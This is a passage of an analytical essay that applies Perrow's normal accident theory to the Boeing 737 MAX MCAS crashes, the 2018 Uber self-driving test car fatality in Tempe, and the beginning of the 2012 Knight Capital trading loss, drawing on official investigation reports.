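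Boeing started its analysis from an unwanted movement of the stabilizer. This was a reasonable way to study the stabilizer, but it hid the problem the accident crews would face, which was trim movement and alarms together. Boeing would have found that combination if it had started from a faulty vane and traced the false reading through every system that used it. The safety assessment of the trim system that the NTSB reviewed did not mention the alarms.

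The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognize the movement, trim away any heavy force at once and follow the memorized checklist. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a response within about four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included NASA and foreign aviation authorities and published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House committee quotes the panel's finding that no study supported the guidance on reaction times, and that pilots in real accidents can take significantly longer. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the two crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

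Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as only "major" because it expected pilots to stop it quickly, so MCAS did not need a second vane. The design therefore relied on pilots to respond if the vane failed, though most did not know MCAS existed. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots repeat the simulator evaluation and left the rating unchanged.

The third row of the table comes from a 2012 simulator session. One Boeing test pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result catastrophic, because the aircraft had gained too much speed. In an email on 1 November 2012, an engineer asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate the failure as catastrophic.

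Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it, although no rule required Boeing to do so. The session is weaker evidence than the committee implies, since it involved a steep turn and an early version of MCAS. But the engineer had asked about pilots who knew about the system, and doubted it was safe to assume that even they would react within four seconds.

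### What Boeing's engineers asked

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the system made some check. The engineer was also an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing delivered the aircraft without such a check.

The subject came up again after a test flight on 13 June 2016, when MCAS kept undoing a pilot's attempts to trim at low speed. The engineer who had asked about the sensor wanted the company to investigate. Two days later, somebody asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That could be true only of faults the computers detected, and on both accident flights they treated the false readings as valid.

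Another engineer asked whether the repeated trimming was a safety issue or only a certification issue. A colleague did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened before Lion Air 610 crashed.

Engineers and pilots met on 22 June and decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated so that it would stop interfering with the low-speed test. According to the minutes, they also discussed a vane failing with a high reading and setting off MCAS. The group concluded that other systems, such as the shaking column, would react to the same failure, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. It acknowledged that this reasoning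 appeared in an email about the meeting but not in the formal certification records.

That judgment holds only if the pilot trims fully back to neutral after each MCAS activation, as Boeing assumed. Nobody seems to have run the obvious simulator test, which would have combined a false vane reading, all the resulting alarms and several activations in a row.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, approved the redesign. He told the House committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly. The engineers who did know these things reported to the heads of their own specialties rather than directly to him.

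### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, the FAA decides what level of additional training its pilots need. The levels run from A, which may mean reading a bulletin, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with no more than Level B training, which they could complete with a lecture or a computer course. In May 2013, Teal listed MCAS among the risks to the goal of keeping this training to 16 hours or less.

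That month, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the system. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, every "new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because they had to change manuals and training. The minutes recorded a concern that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older speed trim system, and an authorized representative agreed.

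MCAS was part of that system, so the description was technically accurate. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster, and did so to change how the column felt. No commercial aircraft had used the stabilizer in this way before.

The training goal affected other decisions. In 2013, an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that the aircraft could compare with its sensor readings. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because they feared it would require simulator training. Boeing also obtained an FAA exception to the requirement for a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The company argued that fitting one to the 737 would be impractical and too expensive. Either system might have helped the accident crews, who faced false airspeed readings and many alarms at once.

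On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's program leaders approved the MCAS redesign. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Prosecutors later brought a fraud charge over what Boeing told the FAA about MCAS.

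Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the omission by arguing that manuals should contain only what pilots find useful. The principle is sensible, since a manual that explained every function would be hard to use in an emergency. But the 2013 minutes list cost and training as the reasons for playing MCAS down, and nothing in them suggests that the group was trying to spare pilots unnecessary detail.

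### How certification divided the analysis

The FAA does not have enough staff to check everything in a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to authorized representatives at the manufacturer. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Delegation is useful because the people who designed a system usually understand it best, but it also means that the FAA may not learn of a problem unless the manufacturer's employees decide to raise it.

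Boeing put the main documents on MCAS into two plans, one for the stabilizer and elevators and another for the autopilot and related computers. The FAA at first kept the safety analyses in both plans for its own review. In December 2016, it accepted the stabilizer analysis and delegated final approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the other analysis because some information needed correcting, then delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing as well. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

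The international panel also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. The FAA writes "issue papers" on significant or unusual features of a new aircraft. It wrote 88 on the MAX, but none about MCAS. The panel thought that a fully informed FAA would probably have asked for one, and that the resulting work would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

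In its first briefings, Boeing presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would act only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely. The Transportation Department's inspector general identified this as part of the problem in a 2020 report that the House committee quotes. A review panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing certification work, according to the aviation news article *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (AIN, 2019). In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded reported such pressure.

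Boeing has denied hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and had described it as new. It also said that they had told regulators about the low-speed version many times, and that FAA staff had observed it during test flights. The panel partly supports this account, accepting that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But the information had gone to separate groups that did not put it together. Boeing could have made the change much clearer, and the FAA could have done more to find out about it.

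### The decision to keep flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after Lion Air 610 crashed, the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning to the MAX's flight manual. The order described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Neither the order nor a Boeing bulletin issued the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

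In December, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it believed its order would limit the risk until Boeing had new software ready. The House committee titled its discussion of this analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

The FAA's decision had some basis in its own numbers. Fifteen crashes over several decades, in a fleet of thousands of aircraft, is about one every few years. Only a small part of that fleet was flying in 2018, and the FAA expected the repair to take months, so the chance of a crash in that time would have seemed low, even without counting any benefit from the order.

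But the MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months when the first one crashed, and one early crash in a small fleet suggests a higher rate than the estimated one every few years in a large fleet. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but it should have made the FAA less confident in the estimate. The order also relied on pilots recognizing the problem and responding correctly, an assumption the Lion Air crash had put in doubt.

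In January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training were still valid. A draft FAA review in February found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied during certification, but no violation of the rules. Ethiopian 302 crashed a month later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Was it foreseeable, and was anyone seriously at fault?

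The second of the four questions is whether the interaction was foreseeable, and people had foreseen most of it. The June 2016 minutes mention a vane that fails high, an MCAS activation and a shaking column, all from one failure, and an engineer had described the gradual loss of trim two days earlier. The first part of the sequence, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, was not unusual. In an analysis that the House committee cites, Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment had damaged these sensors on US aircraft. Before the MAX entered service, Boeing's engineers had asked about both the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands, which were the first two safety issues that the FAA (2020) listed in its review of the aircraft.

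Boeing underestimated how severe it would be if a bad angle-of-attack vane triggered MCAS. It expected pilots to cope, and it considered MCAS minor compared with the other effects of a bad vane. An error like this is much easier to correct than a failure to imagine the sequence at all, because a day in a realistic simulator might have exposed it.

The fourth question, whether anyone had done something seriously wrong, is harder to answer. An engineer who gives a mistaken answer in an email has made an ordinary slip. The people at the June meeting judged poorly, but they may have done so honestly, and Perrow's warning about hindsight applies to them. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had withheld information about MCAS deliberately or through bad judgment.

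Other decisions are harder to excuse. The 2013 group planned to describe MCAS in a way that would reduce scrutiny and training. In August 2017, Boeing learned that the warning of a disagreement between the vanes did not work on most MAX aircraft. It put off the repair until 2020, wrote a notice to airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 gave Lion Air a manual that showed the warning working. Boeing maintained that the warning was not necessary for safety, but even if it believed this, it was knowingly delivering aircraft that did not match the FAA-approved design. The answer to the fourth question is therefore yes, at least for Boeing as an organization, though the evidence against most of the individuals is thinner.

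### Three readings of the crashes

The House committee attributed the crashes to preventable failures of design and management. It found no single cause, but listed bad technical assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and weak supervision by the FAA. These findings fit Perrow's description of a component failure accident, since he counts designs and procedures as components of a system. The design used only one vane, and the procedure depended on pilots recognizing a failure that their training had not covered.

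Other writers have seen the MAX crashes as a system accident. In an influential essay in *IEEE Spectrum* in April 2019, Gregory Travis, a software developer and private pilot, compared the MAX to the space shuttle Challenger, which he considered a normal failure because people had followed the rules and disaster had still happened. Some later evidence supports the comparison. The FAA's draft review found no violations, and Teal defended the aircraft's safety on the grounds that Boeing had followed its process. An analyst using normal accident theory could add that knowledge of MCAS was scattered among so many people that the organization had become as hard to understand as a nuclear plant.

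This reading has several problems. Perrow did not count Challenger as a system accident, because managors had been warned. Travis's essay also lists three design errors (an airframe that needed correcting, software to mask the problem, and a single unreliable sensor to control the software) and concludes that none of them "should have passed muster". It describes bad engineering that people could have rejected. The people who held the scattered knowledge worked for the same company and could have compared what they knew in an afternoon, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not have learned the state of their reactor by asking a colleague.

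A mixed interpretation is more accurate than either. The failure was complex for the pilots, because one bad signal set off several systems and the alarms drew attention away from the trim, but the designers could have foreseen the interaction. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires that nobody anticipated the interaction, however confusing it was for the operators, so on the mixed interpretation this is still a component failure. The main exception is the chain of events on Ethiopian 302, where the false sensor reading kept the thrust high and the speed then made the trim wheel too hard to turn. Boeing knew from the 2012 session that excess speed could make a runaway stabilizer fatal, but there is no evidence that anyone had connected this to the automatic thrust.

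The exception does not make the second crash a system accident. Before it happened, Boeing and the FAA knew that a bad vane could activate MCAS repeatedly and that a trained crew might lose control as a result. Downer's argument about repetition also applies most strongly here, since an accident that depended on a freak combination of failures should not have happened again within five months. Perrow used "normal" for accidents that can be expected over a long run of operation but whose path nobody can predict. The FAA had expected more crashes in a statistical sense, but it had based its estimate on a path it already knew. Whatever one concludes about Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 was preventable by foresight, because the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until Boeing had corrected MCAS.

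## The Uber test car crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 on the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own sensors and software. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber was relying on her to correct its software's mistakes, as Boeing relied on pilots. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

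The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the federal investigation. It reproduces the car's computer records, so there is little dispute about what the software did. People still disagree about how much Vasquez is to blame and whether an attentive operator would have prevented the death.

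### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and there were no reported sensor faults. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right side of the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

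The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in that class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
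| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
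| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognized an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg.

Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the test car's path. The sensors measured her position throughout, but the software never used those measurements to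 work out that she was crossing.

The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and did not assign them the goal of reaching the other side. It could still have predicted from Herzberg's movement that she would cross if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification, but it never classified her as one.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or by increasing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call jerk. When the software detected an emergency, the car held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but nothing alerted her that it had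 begun.

Uber was worried about false alarms, and the concern was reasonable. Software at this stage of development sometimes detects obstacles that do not exist, and a car that brakes violently for no reason can cause a crash. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of these followed sudden braking.

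If the hazard was still there after one second, the car calculated whether it could avoid a collision by braking within its limits. If so, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber expected the operator to handle these cases. According to the agency's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, a public broadcaster in California, Uber restricted emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

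This has some logic, since an obstacle that suddenly appears too close to avoid is more likely than most to be a sensor error. But it meant that the car braked least when a collision was most certain. Hard braking is useful even when a car cannot stop in time, because slowing from 40 mph to 20 mph removes three quarters of the energy of the impact.

The car could have stopped within its own limits if the software had recognized the danger about a second earlier. This is a rough estimate based on Uber's limits, not an NTSB figure. At 44 mph, the car was moving at 19.7 meters per second. Building up to full permitted braking would take 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5), and in that time the car would travel about 25 meters and slow to 14.8 meters per second. It would then need another 16 meters to stop (14.8² ÷ 14), for a total of about 41 meters. A car at 44 mph covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the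 software had until about 2.1 seconds before impact to decide to brake. Delays in the computers and brakes, which this estimate ignores, would make the deadline somewhat earlier. The sensors had detected Herzberg about three and a half seconds before the estimated deadline.

The car could have avoided hitting Herzberg by slowing down, without stopping completely. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only about two more feet to be clear of the car.

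By a similar calculation, the one-second delay probably made less difference than its notoriety suggests. The car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked immediately, within Uber's limit on jerk, it would still have hit her, at about 35 mph instead of 39.

The limits Uber had set for its software mattered more, because the collision was unavoidable at that point only under those limits. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could stop from 43 mph in about 21 meters if the brakes took full effect immediately. Real brakes take a moment to do so, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

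### The missing safeguards

Uber was testing the software because it was unfinished, and the NTSB accepted that such software would make mistakes. The NTSB argued that the danger to the public therefore depended on what other safeguards could catch those mistakes.

Volvo had equipped the XC90 with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's replacement was in some respects weaker than Volvo's system, which could brake to soften a crash.

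After Herzberg's death, Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk at different speeds and angles. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, supports the general conclusion. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, so Volvo's system would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

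Uber had also taken a second person out of the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while another sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. That operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Vasquez had begun her training in the laptop role and switched in October. A colleague might have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it awkward for Vasquez to use her phone.

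Uber could have checked whether operators were paying attention, since each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

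The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in the field. Macrae, drawing on Uber's documents and press reports, adds that engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. Employees could not halt testing over a safety concern. Some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, which would be a case of production pressure, but the evidence for it comes from journalists rather than the official investigation.

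Nobody outside Uber was checking either. Arizona did not ask companies to submit an application or a safety plan if they tested with a person in the car.

### The operator's attention

Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before impact, shortly before the sensors detected Herzberg, and looked up again with about one second left. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

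The camera did not show what Vasquez was looking at. But she had put a phone in that part of the console before setting out, and records from a streaming service show her account was playing a television program throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records show she had not touched it for 19 minutes. According to *Death By Uber 4*, a detailed critique of the investigation by Green, an expert witness on human error, Vasquez has said she was using a messaging app for work.

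The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention when supervising a machine that usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, on aircraft flight decks and in simulated industrial plants. People become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improving the machine can make its supervisor less reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. An operator who looks away on dozens of laps without consequence can easily conclude that watching closely is unnecessary. But her 73 laps were a small fraction of the about 50,000 that Uber's fleet had driven on the route, and they revealed very little about rare dangers.

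Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. This position lets a person take control faster after noticing a hazard, but it does little to help them notice one.

Green objects that "automation complacency" is a circular explanation, in which investigators infer a state of mind from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. But there is other evidence, since experiments have measured how often people miss failures and the camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. His better point is that the term attributes the problem to her state of mind, when it arose from a monotonous job that Uber had designed. Even so, complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a television show, because Vasquez chose to break a rule that Uber had taught her in training.

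The operator had shown earlier in the trip that she could respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The same response would have been too slow if an alarm had sounded only when the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. An earlier warning might have helped. The software had been changing its classification of an object near the car's path for several seconds, and Uber could have programmed it to alert her when this happened, though that would probably have caused many false alarms.

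The NTSB thought an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the next lane, and the agency estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see her and start braking. But Green believes that most ordinary drivers would have hit her. She was wearing dark clothes, her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car, and she approached from the side at a place where drivers would not expect anyone. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away made no difference.

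The evidence on how visible Herzberg was is weak on both sides. A police officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet, but was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. On the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at night found the street much brighter than it looks there.

The braking figures support the NTSB. At 0.92 g, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. If a driver had noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact and taken a second and a half to brake fully, the car would have stopped before reaching her. Green's conclusion that looking at the road would have made no difference is therefore too strong. He has better reason to doubt that a person alone in the car would still be that alert after so many uneventful laps.

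### Which cause came first

The NTSB concluded that the single probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, noting that she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

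*Uber Got Off Easy*, an article on the motoring news site Jalopnik, criticized this order. It objected most to the agency holding Herzberg partly responsible, and argued that a bike path had brought her out in the middle of the block. The NTSB could not establish how she had reached the median, but found that brick paving there looked like a pathway, although signs told pedestrians not to cross.

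*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), published before the final report, uses the crash to illustrate a general pattern. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Tempe police chief said soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

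Elish applies the same idea to the operators at Three Mile Island, and it fits them better than it fits Vasquez. They followed their training and could not see the state of the reactor, whereas she broke a rule and had a clear view of the road. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, with very little support.

Green questions the logic of the ranking. He suggests that the agency was following an old convention in accident investigation, in which the probable cause is the one closest in time to the accident. Herzberg's walk into the car's path was just as close, yet the NTSB listed it only as a contributing cause. The software's failure to predict her path was also close in time, but the agency left it off the list because it regarded such errors as normal in a test. It faulted Uber for not guarding against them.

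The rest of the report criticizes Uber much more than the statement of probable cause does. Of its 19 findings, 11 concern the company and two concern the operator's inattention. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its priority. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), Sumwalt calls the behavior of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". The National Association of City Transportation Officials praised the investigation's attention to systemic causes in *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S.*

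The agency's rules state that its investigations do not assign fault, but most readers will still take "probable cause" to mean the main cause. The ranking is a misleading guide to prevention because Uber's decisions influenced the outcome more than Vasquez's did. Another operator might also have been looking at a phone, as at least 18 others had done. If Uber had found a way to keep Volvo's braking on, it would probably have prevented a fatal crash even with a distracted operator.

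### A system accident?

People often describe the crash as systemic, meaning that its causes extended beyond the car to the company and its regulators. *Models and methods for collision analysis*, for example, used the crash to compare eight methods of accident analysis and find one that covers the whole system. Perrow's term "system accident" requires an interaction that nobody anticipated, which many accidents that are systemic in this broader sense don't involve.

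Macrae draws on Perrow and lists "system accident" among the paper's keywords. Macrae analyzes 48 reports and other documents on the crash and classifies the risks as structural, organizational, technological, epistemic or cultural. The paper applies Perrow's definition less strictly than Perrow did, but the facts in it can support a serious argument that the crash was a system accident.

According to the preliminary report quoted by KQED, all parts of the self-driving system "were operating normally". Several of the software's rules were sensible in isolation, because an object's old track may be misleading if the object turns out to be something else, most unidentified objects beside a road do not move, and most vehicles stay in their lanes. Together, these rules prevented the software from recognizing a pedestrian's direction of travel for about four seconds, and there is no evidence that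 anybody at Uber had predicted this. Two safety systems also interfered with each other, so installing one meant switching off the other. The system was tightly coupled, with 1.2 seconds between the first recognition of danger and the impact. The operator could not see how the software was classifying what lay ahead.

This is a good description of what happened inside the software, but it does not make the crash as a whole a system accident. Uber expected that its software would sometimes fail to respond to a pedestrian, which is why it put an operator in the car, and it did not need to predict exactly how the software would fail to guard against this. Emergency braking, a second operator or a working check on the operator's attention could each have prevented the death, whatever caused the software to fail.

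The answers to the four questions mostly agree. The failures were not independent, because three design choices all relied on the operator watching the road. Uber switched off Volvo's braking, suppressed its own for a second and chose not to soften a crash. It then removed the second operator from the car and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching. When the operator stopped watching, all three design choices became dangerous at once.

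The danger was also foreseeable. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course, using motorized dummies as pedestrians. Its software had no provision for the same hazard, and Uber had the equipment to discover this. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He wrote with hindsight, but Uber had known about the phone use and the pedestrians beforehand. Green also mentions an Uber engineer who raised concerns a few days before the crash.

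Vasquez did not need to know anything about the software to respond to a person in the road, one of the simplest hazards a driver can face. By the time she looked up, though, she was as helpless as Perrow's crane operator. The strongest evidence that she could not have understood and stopped what was happening is that the software gave no warning before then, because a driver who trusts the car has no way of knowing that it has failed to recognize someone.

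Vasquez did something seriously wrong, if the streaming records mean what they appear to mean. Uber's conduct is harder to judge because most of its choices had a technical reason. The NTSB acknowledged that briefly suppressing a maneuver "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", and the tablet made the operator's recording task easier. Uber's serious fault was to combine these choices and test the car on public roads, at up to 45 mph, without employing anyone whose main job was to assess the combined risk. By Perrow's standard, that makes Herzberg's death a component failure accident, and the most important component to fail was Uber's procedure for testing the car.

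## The Knight Capital trading loss, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Like Boeing and Uber, it relied on people to catch its software's mistakes, but its staff watched a screen of running totals while the software made about 1,500 trades a second.

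The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated the loss. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the main account of what happened. Knight accepted the order and a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The order concentrates on the rules Knight broke and gives few of the engineers' reasons for what they did. An online article, *The Knight Capital Disaster*, fills some of the gaps, but its author describes it as second- or third-hand, and it contradicts the SEC on some details.

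### Parent and child orders

A broker with a large order to fill usually splits it up, because a single venue may not have enough shares on offer. Knight called the original the parent order and the smaller ones child orders. Its router, a program called SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. The router was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had together bought or sold the quantity in the parent order.

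In the summer of 2012, Knight was changing the router for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of trading individual investors' orders on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) notes that the exchange issued three other changes to its trading rules on launch day. A fixed date four weeks after approval could have created production pressure, but neither the SEC nor the online account describes anyone at Knight cutting corners to meet it.

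### An old function and a reused flag

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Power Peg kept an order open at a set price and renewed it whenever somebody traded against it. It was meant to keep sending orders and stop only when a running count of the shares traded reached the required number.

In 2005, Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This left Power Peg without a working count, but Knight did not retest the function, so the fault stayed on its servers for seven years. According to the online account, Power Peg's automated tests began to fail after the change, and engineers deleted them because the function was no longer in use. If that is right, the tests had detected the fault, and the engineers had an understandable reason for ignoring it.

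The engineers on the 2012 update needed a way to mark orders for the new program. Each order carried a set of flags, fields that switch an option on or off. All the flags had been assigned, according to the online account, so an engineer reused the one that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight planned to delete the Power Peg code in the same update, which would have left the flag with only its new meaning. On a server without the update, however, the flag would still start Power Peg.

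Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed. In the online account, the technician ran a script that was supposed to update every server, but it skipped one that was down for maintenance and reported success. That account puts the number of servers at ten, but the SEC's figure of eight is more likely to be right. In both accounts, one server still had the old code on 1 August.

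### How one order became thousands

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares at a time. On an updated server, the count rises by 100 with each trade. It reaches 1,000 after ten trades, and the router stops.

On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg, which has no working count of the shares filled. The first ten trades complete the customer's order, but Power Peg still treats all 1,000 shares as outstanding and sends an eleventh child order. Later trades don't reduce that total either, so Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system did register that the parent orders were complete, but Knight had not set it up to pass this information to the router.

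The old code processed 212 parent orders on 1 August, producing more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares. Each parent order averaged about 19,000 trades of roughly 100 shares, or seven trades a second. At that rate, the customer in the example would have had all 1,000 shares within two seconds, and Knight would have bought almost 1.9 million more for itself over the rest of the 45 minutes.

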